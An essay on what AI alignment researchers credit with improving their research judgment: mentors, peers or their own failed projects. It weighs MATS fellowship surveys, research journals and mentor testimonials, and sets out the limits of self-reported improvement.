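# What alignment researchers report changed their research judgment, and how far the reports can be trusted

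## What research judgment is, and what would show that it had changed

Research judgment is the ability to choose good questions, design informative tests, notice when a line of work is failing and decide when to stop. People who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as their makers and users intend, often call it "research taste". Employers in the field want it and have trouble finding it. MATS, a fellowship that trains alignment researchers, conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and described it as perhaps the "most essential and elusive skill" to cultivate. Many alignment researchers can say what they think improved their judgment, usually a mentor, a failed project or a group of colleagues. Whether they are right matters to programmes that use senior researchers' time for teaching and to newcomers deciding where to spend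 their first years.

### An experiment and a decision

In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, had to decide whether to continue with sparse autoencoders, a method that it and much of the field had put a lot of work into. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active units out of very many. Researchers hope that each unit stands for a concept a person can recognise, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to check the units against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore trained detectors for a practical task, spotting requests with harmful intent, and tested them on disguised requests of kinds absent from the training data. They reasoned that a detector based on a few real concepts would pick up fewer accidental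 patterns than one that read all the raw activity, and so would cope better with unfamiliar disguises.

The autoencoder detectors did worse than a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. Applied to the raw activity, the probe performed almost perfectly, even on the new disguises. A detector that used a single autoencoder unit could not fit its own training examples. One that used about twenty units could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team adapted the autoencoders to chat data in case a mismatch with that data was the cause, but this closed only about half the gap.

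Building the datasets and training the detectors took technical skill. The team needed judgment to choose a task that people outside interpretability care about, and to test its own method against a strong baseline that needs little compute. It needed judgment again after the experiments, because the accuracy figures were not enough to decide what to do next. Smith and colleagues called them "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also weighed other groups' failures on related tasks, the contrived settings of the few successes and the known defects of the autoencoders. They then paused fundamental work on the method, leaving open the possibility of resuming it, and kept the method as a tool for jobs such as debugging datasets. An equally skilled team with the same figures could have spent another six months building better autoencoders.

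Some specialists might have defended that team. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost this contest, so the loss revealed little about autoencoders in particular. Marks thought interpretability researchers had shown bad judgment in choosing their practical tests. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, answered that the experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of view, and agreed that the choice of tasks could be better. Later work has not settled the argument. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial case where those features were known. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) argues that the method may be poor at acting on known concepts and still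 be powerful for finding unknown ones. If specialists cannot agree on whether an experienced team decided well, even with its reasons in print, telling whether a beginner's decisions have improved will be harder still.

### Two definitions

MATS selects and trains people on what it calls depth, breadth and taste. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in their retrospective on the winter 2023-24 programme, define taste as good judgment about research direction and strategy. It covers which questions and sub-questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and present findings, and when to stop or pivot. It also covers how to weigh the risk that a finding will make AI systems more capable, which matters especially in safety work. Depth means command of a specialist subject, and breadth means familiarity with the field's organisations, research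 agendas and tools.

Nanda, who has mentored in several MATS cohorts, uses the phrase more broadly, to cover every open-ended decision in a project, down to which odd result deserves a closer look. He includes much of what MATS classes as depth and breadth, such as knowing how the models work, what others have tried and which problems matter. He also includes conviction, the confidence that keeps a researcher going through setbacks.

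The difference matters when someone reports a change. A fellow might spend three months learning how language models work inside and pick better experiments as a result. Much of that gain is depth under MATS's scheme but taste under Nanda's, so two fellows with the same gain could honestly give different answers to a question about their taste.

After the 2025 interviews, MATS defined taste a little differently, as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects and set priorities "without constant guidance". The last condition matters because a fellow who makes good choices because a mentor vetoes the bad ones may not have acquired good judgment.

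### How mentoring programmes work

Mentoring programmes in alignment pair early-career researchers with senior ones for some months. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) calls its participants fellows, but called them scholars in older documents. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to its *Summer 2022* page, and by January 2026 the programme had supported more than 500 researchers. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, on a project they shape with a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or a research nonprofit. According to MATS (2026), a research manager checks in regularly and helps with stalled projects, fellows write a research plan and present a poster, and the cohort shares an office, meals and housing. MATS also reports that over 80% of fellows then receive an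 extension of 6 to 12 months. Pivotal, a similar fellowship in London, offers nine weeks of research with weekly one-to-one meetings with an outside mentor and a cohort of about 25 peers.

This design makes the reports hard to interpret. Fellows get a mentor, a project and peers at about the same time, so any of these could be the reason their judgment improved. Selection could also explain the improvement. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection data and counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. People chosen from so large a pool might have improved quickly anywhere. That would be a selection effect, a difference due to who got in rather than what the programme did.

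### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says "my mentor changed my judgment" is usually making three claims. They mean that their judgment improved, since hardly anyone says this to report a decline, and that the mentor caused the improvement. They also imply that their judgment would not have improved without the mentor.

Suppose a fellow arrives with a habit of continuing unclear experiments for a month, and leaves able to recognise a dead end within a week. Her judgment has improved. If she learned this when a month of her own work failed, and her mentor only agreed afterwards that she had been right to drop it, then the mentor did not cause the improvement. She may well credit him anyway, because she felt sure only when he agreed.

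In a different version of the story, the mentor asks her before each experiment what result would make her stop, and she starts asking herself the same question. Here he did cause the improvement. But to join the programme she had turned down a doctoral supervisor who asks every student that question. She would have learned the same habit from the supervisor in the same year, so the counterfactual claim is false.

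The causal claim is enough for a senior researcher who wants to know which habits to pass on, but a funder deciding whether to pay for another cohort needs the counterfactual claim. So does an applicant choosing between two offers.

Judging whether research judgment has improved requires a standard, and the field hardly has one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model. When the researchers worked alone, their preferences between proposals matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. A fellow whose choices come to resemble a mentor's has certainly changed, and that mentor will probably call it progress, but another mentor might not.

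### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Did judgment improve? | Did the mentor cause it? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | Weak support | Opinion, if the question asks | Opinion, if the question asks |
| Essay | Weak support | Some support, through detail | Little |
| Interview | Weak support | Some support, through follow-up questions | A little, if the interviewer asks |
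| Published testimonial | Very weak support | Very weak support | Very weak support |
| Notes kept at the time | Some support | Some support, through the order of events | Little |
| Mentor rating | Some support, if repeated | None | None |
| Tested performance | Good support, if repeated | Only with a comparison group | Only with a comparison group |

Survey answers, essays, interviews and testimonials are all self-reports, meaning people's own statements about their skill, how it changed or what changed it. For instance, scholars in the winter 2023-24 programme reported an average gain in taste of 1.35 points out of 10, which shows what they believed but not what caused the gain. Rocket and colleagues also asked scholars at the start of that programme what they would most likely be doing if MATS did not exist. Eight of them, or 13%, expected to be doing alignment research with a mentor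 anyway. Asking at the start was a good choice, because gratitude for the programme was less likely to influence the answers. But the answers were about how scholars would have spent the winter, which is only indirect evidence of what their judgment would have been by the end of it.

Essays and interviews can add detail that surveys lack, such as what the mentor asked and which plan the researcher then dropped. But the researcher chooses which episodes to tell, and with a testimonial, the publisher also chooses what to print. MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme with a sentence from Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research: "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." Hobbhahn is well placed to make this counterfactual claim, but it concerns the founding of an organisation rather than a change in research judgment. A programme also has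 little reason to advertise with fellows who would have done as well elsewhere.

Notes kept at the time are rarer and in some ways better. *Thomas Kwa's research journal* contains near-daily entries published in late 2023. Kwa had been steering a Go-playing network towards the worst possible moves, and in one entry he recorded that it was just playing in two of the corners. He had worked for about 14 days before he looked at the moves, and wished he had checked earlier. He kept the project and planned a new training run that ruled out the trivial behaviour.

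On 25 November Kwa judged that better methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a given task, were likely to be useful, partly because they might help to remove capabilities from a model. On 28 November he spoke with Buck Shlegeris, a senior researcher at Redwood Research, and noted as a lesson that someone who wants to remove capabilities should perhaps aim at that directly. He now thought he would have to choose between finding circuits and removing capabilities. His notes date this change to within three days, which few people could do from memory years later. The cause is less clear, because on the day of the conversation a member of an online study group had also led him to a paper that already did over half of what he hoped circuit-finding would eventually do, and he raised it with Shlegeris. The notes don't show how much Shlegeris, the study group member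 and the paper each influenced him, or whether the new direction was better.

Mentor ratings at least come from someone other than the learner. In winter 2023-24, mentors assessed 56 scholars and thought 77% of them capable of a first-author paper at a top conference. A single rating like this can't show whether a scholar's judgment changed, and it may not measure judgment separately from other abilities. Across several cohorts, MATS found that one general factor accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in mentors' scores, with all four sub-scores moving together. MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every separate score, though the abilities themselves may also be correlated.

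A performance-based measure, in which independent raters score work against a fixed rubric, avoids some of these problems. MATS already does parts of this. Its alumni have graded scholars' research plans, and nearly 400 applicants for summer 2026 took a test that, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, asked them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. The test helps mentors choose fellows, but to show improvement, the same people would have to take a comparable test months later. Showing that mentoring caused the improvement would also require a comparison with similar people who had no mentor, perhaps applicants who narrowly missed a place.

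### The rival answers

Mentors are the most common explanation for better judgment in alignment research. A mentor can point out in an afternoon what a project might take months to reveal, and a learner can watch how an experienced person reasons. Others give more credit to their own projects, especially the failures, because an observed result, such as Kwa's network repeatedly playing in the corner, is harder to dispute than a mentor's opinion.

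Peers are a third candidate. They see more of the learner's daily work than a mentor at a weekly meeting does, and they often know which ideas someone else has already tried. Near-peers, who are only slightly more experienced than the learner, may also remember making the same mistakes.

A sceptic would say that we cannot tell from the reports which of these is right. Fellows meet all three influences at once, may misremember how they used to choose, and may credit whoever they feel grateful to. A sceptic can accept that mentors sometimes make a large difference and still doubt the reports, because a fellow's sincere report might read much the same if the mentor had made none.

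## What surveys of participants and alumni report

Nearly all the survey evidence comes from MATS, which asked scholars to rate their own research judgment at the end of the summer 2023 programme, and at both the start and the end of the winter 2023-24 programme. It also asked scholars and alumni how much they had valued their mentors and peers. Together, these answers don't support the conclusion that what people valued most improved their judgment, and one result counts slightly against it.

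### How much scholars thought they had improved

In summer 2023, 60 scholars in the MATS program spent about eight weeks doing research under 15 mentors. Afterwards, MATS asked them how far the program had "improved your ability to independently iterate on research direction", which means revising what one is working on without someone else steering. The scale ran from 1 (no change) to 10 (a significant increase). Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported an average of 6.9 in their detailed results and 7.0 in their summary.

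Scholars could not use the scale to report that their judgment had got worse, and the wording of the question attributed any improvement to MATS. MATS also didn't ask them to subtract what they would have learned anyway, although it did in a neighbouring question about technical skills, where 1 meant no improvement "compared to my counterfactual summer" and the average was 7.2. Half of the cohort said they might otherwise have spent the summer doing research independently, and some of them would presumably have learned to change direction from that too.

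MATS used a better method for the winter programme. It asked "How well can you independently iterate on research direction?" at the start and again at the end, and scholars could not see their first answers when they gave the second. As examples of the skill it mentioned designing and updating research proposals, noticing confusion and leaving unproductive directions. It also described five points on the scale:

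| Rating | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lot of guidance on research direction |
| 3 | Not often confident, without help, about when to stop one direction and pivot to another |
| 5 | Can tell when stuck, but can't necessarily find a direction that will work |
| 8 | Can usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone |
| 10 | Could lead a research team |

The average gain of 1.35 points is hard to interpret because Rocket and colleagues don't report an average starting score. A scholar who started at 5 could already tell when she was stuck. She would finish at 6.35, a little under halfway to 8, and would be better at finding a way out but, by her own account, still not usually able to do it alone. A scholar who started at 3 would finish at 4.35, about two-thirds of the way to reliably noticing that she is stuck. A scholar with the average gain would have had to start at 6.65 to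 finish at 8.

The average could also hide large differences between scholars that would matter a great deal to a funder. The average rise would be 1.35 if 45% of scholars had climbed from 5 to 8 and the rest had not moved, or if every scholar had gone from 5 to 6.35. Nearly half the cohort would have become able to direct their own research within ten weeks in the first case, but nobody would have in the second.

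Another problem with the scale is that it puts several abilities in a fixed order. Its lower half is about knowing when to stop, and its upper half is about finding something better to do. Many people may learn these in that order, but a scholar who has plenty of good ideas and clings to failing ones has no obvious rating. If she learned during the programme to drop bad projects quickly, she might have rated herself 8 both before and after, because she could always find fruitful directions, and the average would not have reflected her improvement.

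Confidence also affects the ratings. The description at 3 is about how confident a scholar feels, so someone who feels surer about when to pivot can move up without pivoting more wisely. One summer scholar, explaining their answer to that year's question, wrote that they had mostly gained the self-confidence to propose hypotheses. Nanda, who counts conviction as part of taste, might accept that as a real improvement, but a funder who wanted to know whether scholars now chose better projects probably would not.

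The summer average of 6.9 and the winter gain of 1.35 are compatible, although 6.9 is about two-thirds of the way up the scale from "no change" and 1.35 is only 15% of the distance from 1 to 10. A person might reasonably call a rise from 5 to 6.35 a significant increase. MATS also asked both cohorts, before and after, how well they understood the research agendas of the major alignment organisations. The average gain was 1.75 points in the summer and 1.93 in the winter. Since the cohorts reported similar gains when asked nearly the same question in the same way, most of the apparent difference in how much their judgment improved probably comes from the change of question.

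Scholars in the winter cohort reported larger gains in knowledge than in judgment. Their ratings rose by 1.93 points for understanding other organisations' agendas and 1.53 for technical skills, compared with 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for theory of change (an account of how one's research would make good outcomes from AI more likely). The descriptions attached to the four scales differ, so the order should not be given much weight. It would make sense if ten weeks were long enough to learn technical tools and read up on a field, but rather short for seeing whether one's own choices turn out well. At the end of the programme, one scholar wrote "Research taste" in the space for other obstacles to a successful career.

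Scholars may also have changed the standard they judge themselves by during the programme. A scholar who learns what a good research decision looks like may realise that her first rating was too generous. The average gain would then understate scholars' progress.

### Mentors against peers

MATS has asked about the value of mentors in three ways, and peers come out ahead in only one of them.

| Survey | Who answered | What MATS counted | Mentors | Peers |
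|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Scholars from a cohort of 60 | Those who said at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor | 61% | No comparable figure |
| Winter 2023-24 | 61 scholars | Those who called it the "most valuable part of MATS" | 38% | Half of those who did not choose mentorship |
| Alumni, early to mid 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes, a 46% response | Those who called it the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value | 72% | 82% |

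For the summer question, scholars divided up the programme's value, so a larger share for the mentor meant a smaller share for something else. Many scholars who gave their mentor a small share still reviewed that mentor warmly, and mentors' average rating was 8.0 out of 10. Rocket and colleagues attributed this to some scholars valuing the cohort and the wider Berkeley research community highly. An excellent mentor who gave the same advice would get a smaller share in a year when the scholar's colleagues were also excellent.

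Among scholars who rated their mentors equally highly, those who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organisation that summer tended to give the mentor more of the credit. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these scholars already had some connection to the field, so the introductions and the company of peers added less for them. If they are right, two scholars could learn the same lesson from the same mentor, and one could give the mentor 70% of the credit while the other gave 40%, because the second had arrived knowing nobody.

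In winter 2023-24, scholars rated mentorship in one of four categories: little or no value, a small portion, a significant portion, or the most valuable part of MATS. The 38% who chose the top category would be about 23 of 61 scholars, though MATS elsewhere says 56 filled in the final survey and doesn't explain the difference. Half of the other 38 scholars would be 19 people who put peers first. But 15 scholars called nothing the most valuable part, and if MATS excluded them before calculating that half, only about 12 put peers first. So between about a fifth and a third of scholars put peers first, fewer than put mentors first on either reading.

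The order reversed in the alumni survey, with peers ahead of mentorship. If all 72 alumni answered both questions, about 59 put peers in the top two categories and 52 put mentorship there. MATS reported those two categories together, so the results don't show which influence people ranked first. For example, seven of ten alumni might call mentorship the most valuable part and peers a significant portion, while one calls peers a significant portion and mentorship a small one, and two think little of either. Peers would then lead by 80% to 70%, although seven of the ten would rank mentorship first.

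The winter question has the opposite weakness, because it records only first choices. If a scholar valued her peers almost as much as her mentor, her answer still counts only toward the mentors' total.

Both results would make sense if peers were useful to nearly everyone, while mentors mattered most to some scholars and little to others. MATS's comments on the alumni survey lend this some support. They say that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience, while those who provided the most had more of both. Even the median scholar's mentor in winter 2023-24 spent only two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the whole research phase, while peers were in the same office every day.

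The change of question may not fully explain the reversal. The alumni came from earlier cohorts, some had left the programme more than two years before, and 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS. People who still work with their former peers have a reason to value them that scholars in their final week do not yet have. Also, fewer than half of the alumni who could have responded did so. To separate the effect of the question from the effect of time, MATS would have to ask the same people the same question twice.

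### What alumni credited in 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people answered, with recent cohorts the most heavily represented. The published results come from an unsigned May 2026 website with 31 analyses of internal MATS data, intended to help plan the selection of fellows for autumn 2026. The MATS staff page lists selection and impact analysis as responsibilities of the Program Team but doesn't link anyone to the site.

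One table on the site counts the ways alumni thought MATS had affected them. Alumni mentioned increased research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times, a reference from a mentor 21 times, one-to-one support from MATS staff 13 times and other reasons 6 times. According to the accompanying commentary, connections and résumé "dominate the list" and alumni named skill less often, but skill has the most mentions in the table.

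The commentator may have added up the mentions of résumé, connections and references, which total 75. That sum would support a claim that alumni mentioned career advancement more often than improving their skills. But one person could have ticked all three, and the total depends on how many options the form gave each topic. If it had offered separate options for coding, experimental design and choosing projects, skill might have received more mentions too.

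MATS does not report the wording of the question or how many people saw it. The mentions add up to 126, so at least a few people must have ticked more than one option. The 32 who named skill are 26% of all 123 respondents, but they would be a much larger share if only alumni with a job to report were asked.

The 2025 question may also have been about jobs, because its options resemble those in the 2024 survey, where MATS asked how it had helped alumni through hiring rounds. In 2024, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could recognise. If the 2025 question was also about jobs, the answers are about how people got hired. A mentor who had greatly improved a fellow's judgment, and whose name had also helped the fellow get hired at Anthropic, might then be listed only as a reference.

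The table can't show whether mentors or peers did more to improve research judgment. "Research/technical skill" combines judgment with abilities such as programming, and it records what people gained rather than who helped them gain it. A fellow who had learned to choose better questions would probably tick "skill" whether she had learned this from her mentor or from a colleague. The respondents were probably also more engaged and successful than alumni in general, a caveat given on the site.

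### Value is not a change in judgment

People can value a part of a programme without learning judgment from it. In winter 2023-24 the median scholar said that mentorship and the office, which had common rooms and a large library, each provided a significant portion of the programme's value. The office may have helped indirectly by putting scholars near one another, but presumably few of them would credit it with teaching them research judgment, such as when to abandon a project. One alumnus praised the programme for two months without having to think about food or logistics. Mentors can also be valuable for reasons other than judgment, and scholars explaining their answers mentioned access to computing power, introductions to collaborators and help with papers.

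The reverse can happen too. A mentor who tells a scholar in the seventh week that her project has no future may improve her judgment more than anyone else does. But she may still leave the programme with no paper and a low opinion of the mentorship.

MATS has not published results from any question in these surveys about which experience changed a scholar's judgment. Some of the written comments partly answer that question. When asked about research direction in the summer survey, one scholar credited colleagues who talked about their research all day and could quickly say whether an approach would work. When asked about mentors, another said a mentor's research taste had steered them away from far less promising work. Neither scholar was asked what changed their judgment, though, and MATS chose which comments to publish.

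The question that came closest to asking directly what changed scholars' research judgment was about seminars. In optional surveys during the winter programme, scholars rated talks by visiting researchers from 1 (not worth attending) to 10 ("significantly updated your research interests or priorities"), and the average was 6.8. Unlike the questions about mentors and peers, this one ties a particular experience to a change in what a person wants to work on. But the scale measures enjoyment at the bottom and changed priorities at the top, so a scholar could give a 7 to an interesting talk that had changed nothing. The ratings also don't show whether changes in priorities were for the better.

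MATS has asked much more precise causal questions about topics other than research judgment. It asked winter scholars by what percentage meetings with their research manager had changed the amount they accomplished, and the median answer was 10%. It then asked how much of the managers' value a mentor could have provided with the same extra time, and whether the mentor would have agreed to spend it. It also asked alumni whether their publications would have existed without MATS, and 78% answered that they possibly or probably would not. These answers are guesses about what caused an outcome or what would have happened otherwise, but MATS could have asked for the same kind of guesses about judgment.

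Only the summer 2023 MATS survey allows credit for mentors and self-rated improvement to be compared in the same people. That summer, MATS split research taste into two questions, the one about iterating on research direction and another about developing a theory of change, where scholars rated their improvement at 5.9 out of 10 on average. Rocket and colleagues looked for answers that correlated with how much of the programme's value scholars credited to their mentors, after adjusting for how highly each scholar had rated the mentor. Scholars who gave their mentors less credit tended to report more improvement in developing a theory of change. The analysts took this as a sign that coaching by MATS staff, and other activities meant to encourage such thinking, had helped independently of the mentors.

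This association is only weak evidence against the value of mentors. The cohort was small, the report doesn't give the size of the association, and with so many survey answers to compare, a few would correlate by chance. The pattern could also arise because the answers are shares of a total. A scholar who got a lot out of the coaching has to give the mentor a smaller share, even if the mentor taught her just as much. And the associations that Rocket and colleagues list don't include the question about iterating on research direction, which is closer to what most people in the field mean by research judgment. Still, an association in the opposite direction would have better supported the inference from the 61% figure that mentors improved scholars' judgment.

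Other published surveys add little on this point because they report mainly on careers and satisfaction, and a person can enter the field or enjoy the training without getting better at choosing what to work on. When 36 winter scholars continued their projects from April to July 2024, most had less contact with their mentors, which gave them a chance to find out how well they could steer their own work. MATS surveyed 16 of them at the end and followed up with 18 about five months after the programme, but it reported mainly on careers, publications and the help they had from research managers. More recently, Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS, reported that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that participants in the latest programme at the time rated it 9.4 out of 10. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, used survey data to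 estimate that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers.

A more useful survey could first ask scholars to name a project or experiment they would handle differently now than when they arrived, and to say what they would do instead. It could then ask what changed their minds and whether they would probably have changed them anyway. Scholars who could not name such a project or experiment would also be informative, particularly if they had just rated their improvement at 7 out of 10.

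## The case that mentors change judgment, by criticism and by example

The case for mentors rests on arguments about how people learn and on researchers' accounts of particular mentors, because MATS's surveys don't ask what changed scholars' judgment. A mentor could improve a learner's judgment by criticism, explaining why some of her ideas won't work until she can spot the bad ones herself. Or he could do it by example, if she spends enough time with him to pick up how he thinks, including habits he couldn't put into words. A busy mentor can give a good deal of criticism in half an hour a week, but that gives her very little time to absorb how he thinks.

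### Why a mentor's verdicts are valuable

Nanda starts from how long researchers wait to find out whether they were right. A programmer usually knows within minutes or hours whether code works. In a 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda told Rob Wiblin that a researcher may learn within days or weeks whether an experiment was good, but may need months to learn whether the project was. Someone who finishes three projects a year gets only three results from which to learn how to choose them. Nanda compares the learner to a neural network, which predicts badly until it has seen plenty of examples.

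A mentor can supply more examples. When a learner is choosing between two experiments, an experienced researcher can often say which to run before the learner has tried either. Nanda compares this to supervised learning, in which a model gets the right answer with each training example, and compares working alone to reinforcement learning, in which a model acts first and finds out later how well it did.

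To get more from each answer, Nanda advises learners to predict what the mentor will say, and why, before asking. If a learner expects the mentor to choose A and he chooses B, he has probably seen something she missed, and she can ask what it was. Without a prediction, she may find the answer sensible and assume she would have said the same. Nanda also recommends repeating the mentor's reasoning back in one's own words and asking what is missing.

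Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, had made a similar argument earlier. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) suggests that learners list research ideas, have a mentor they respect rate each one from 1 to 10, and discuss the ideas on which they still disagree after reflection. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he said this was probably the most useful of his exercises. His only evidence was that he thought exercises like these had helped him and an occasional person he had mentored. Nanda's agreement may not be independent support, because he had worked with Olah at Anthropic (Filan, 2023) and they may have formed the view together.

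### Ten ideas in an hour

Suppose a learner brings ten ideas to her mentor and writes down the score she expects for each before he scores them. This combines Olah's exercise with Nanda's advice.

| Idea | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score she expects | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Score he gives | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

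Her predictions are within a point on seven ideas, so they spend the hour on ideas 2, 5 and 6. Idea 2 was to find where a language model represents its goals, and idea 6 was to measure how sincere its written reasoning is. He objects to both because she has no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Idea 5, which she had thought dull, was to check whether a popular method beats a simple baseline. He likes it because either result would change what people do. She can now ask of her next ten ideas how she would know if the answer were wrong. Trying the first ten herself, at three months each, would have taken two and a half years.

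How much she learns from his scores depends on how often he is right. Suppose that half of all ideas like hers are good, and that finishing a project always reveals whether the idea was good. A finished project then gives her one bit of information. A verdict from a mentor who is right with probability p gives her 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains after she hears it. If he is right 80% of the time, each verdict gives her 0.28 bits, and she learns nearly as much from ten as from three finished projects. If he is right 60% of the time, each gives her 0.03 bits, and ten give her a little under a third as much as a finished project, which is still a lot to learn in an hour.

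Real mentors may pick the better of two proposals closer to 60% of the time than 80%. When Baig and colleagues asked safety researchers to compare research proposals, those working alone agreed with colleagues 53% of the time. Two people who are each right with probability p, and who make their mistakes independently, agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If that describes these researchers, and one proposal in each pair really was better, each was right about 62% of the time. By the same formula, the 68% agreement on judgments that researchers held confidently after discussion corresponds to 80% accuracy. Discussion may have made them agree more without making them more accurate, but the figures give some reason to think that the conversation in Olah's exercise is more useful than the scores.

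The calculation also assumes that a mentor's mistakes are independent. If he overrates every idea that uses his favourite method, his ten scores will repeat that mistake several times, and she may learn it.

### Criticism every Thursday

*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a fellow in the January to March 2026 programme, describes frequent criticism from the fellow's mentors, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Every Thursday the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments and plan the next week's. The fellow found the mentors' precise feedback extremely valuable, if "a little soul-crushing" when it became clear that a full day's work had been doomed from the start.

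The fellow had arrived thinking of themselves as fast and ambitious, and wrote that the mentors showed them they could be much more so. The fellow began running 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of two for eight hours, which uses the same amount of computing and gives an answer the same morning. But they attributed this change to realising that MATS was paying, so it isn't clear how much the mentors influenced it.

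The fellow also repeated some mistakes in setting up experiments, each time sure it wouldn't happen again, and mildly regretted not keeping a log of them. Nanda's argument depends on learners retaining what they learn from each piece of feedback, but this account suggests that people can recognise and understand an error and still repeat it a few weeks later.

### Borrowed judgment

Mentors can improve a fellow's research without improving the fellow's judgment. Nanda told Wiblin that he takes on eight MATS fellows at a time, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He often doesn't read their code. He concentrates on prioritisation and research taste, which take him little time to provide and which fellows would find hard to replicate. He advises newcomers not to worry about taste at first, but to learn the skills that give faster feedback and ideally find a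 mentor whose taste they can rely on in the meantime.

This advice is sensible, but a fellow who follows it should expect her projects to improve well before her own choices do. One scholar quoted by Rocket and colleagues said that their mentor's advice about research directions was consistently good, and that they would have done far less valuable work alone. The scholar was strongly endorsing the mentor's judgment, but we could learn about the scholar's own judgment only from what they chose to work on afterwards, without him.

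Scholars vary in how much they borrow from their mentors. In the winter 2023-24 programme, mentors most often shaped a project that the scholar had some part in choosing, but some assigned topics or offered a list. A scholar who was assigned a topic could finish with an excellent paper without having practised choosing a topic.

### Absorbing how a mentor thinks

In MATS's 2024 survey, an alumnus wrote that the most valuable part of the programme was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", meaning their pictures of how things work and what matters. The alumnus thought this came mostly from mentorship, though other contact with experienced people could provide it too. Their example was their understanding of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That is knowledge, which MATS would class as depth rather than taste, though the alumnus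 may well have absorbed judgment in the same way.

A scholar in the winter programme came closer to describing judgment. Rocket and colleagues report that the scholar praised their mentor's "research instinct" and found it hugely valuable to talk through different thought processes with him present. He was present only by video call, so if this was learning by example, it did not require meeting in person.

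The case for learning by example is that experts can't explain everything they do. An experienced researcher may feel that a graph looks wrong before he can say why. A learner who watches him read it may notice that he looks first at the number of data points, which he might never have thought to mention, and start doing so herself. If he told her only his conclusion, she would just find out that this graph was misleading.

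Learning by example takes time, and programmes don't provide much time with mentors. *What I Like About MATS and Research Management*, a blog post about the role of MATS's research managers, gives 30 minutes a week as the default meeting between mentor and participant, or six hours over a twelve-week programme. Most of that time presumably goes on the latest results. If mentors changed judgment mainly by example, we might expect short programmes like MATS to change it rather little.

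Turner and Cloud advertise a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes between Turner and each scholar, a team lunch and occasional meetings with Cloud. On their page, Alex Infanger, a former scholar, says that many discussions with Cloud were a large part of what matured Infanger's thinking about how research leads to safer AI. Infanger doubted that a doctorate, a company internship or another MATS mentor would have had the same effect. Most testimonials don't describe a change in judgment, explain what caused it and consider whether it would have happened otherwise. But this one appears on a recruiting page, and Infanger doesn't mention any project that once seemed worth pursuing and that Infanger would now reject.

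### Four researchers and one mentor

A more revealing set of accounts comes from a team that worked with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment. Thomas Kwa, Peter Barnett and Vivek Hebbar began in September 2022, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May 2023. All four describe the year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written dialogue. They had no programme to advertise, and they disagreed with one another despite having the same mentor.

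Gillen was the most positive. He said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life, and he called Soares's advice on research methods over the last few months incredibly valuable. Soares would look at the team's work, point out when it was "going off the rails" and give them signs for recognising similar mistakes. Nanda makes almost exactly the same case for criticism, in which each correction comes with a general lesson.

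Barnett described something closer to absorbing Soares's way of thinking. Looking back, he thought he had been confused a year earlier. With what he called his "Nate-hat" on, he could now see why Soares would expect a given proposal for making AI safe to fail. He was disappointed with the team's research but felt like much less of an idiot about alignment.

In a brief account, Hebbar said he was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June, and that it definitely wouldn't have happened without Soares's mentorship. That is a clear counterfactual claim, but it concerns one project, not his judgment in general.

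Kwa was underwhelmed. He had joined partly because he hoped Soares would make the team much better at alignment research, and he said this hope came closer to being true than any of his others. He had learned to think more concretely about cognition and understood the alignment problem much better. But he called it a "huge confounder" that the whole field had acquired more concrete research directions over the same year, so he might have come to understand the problem better anywhere.

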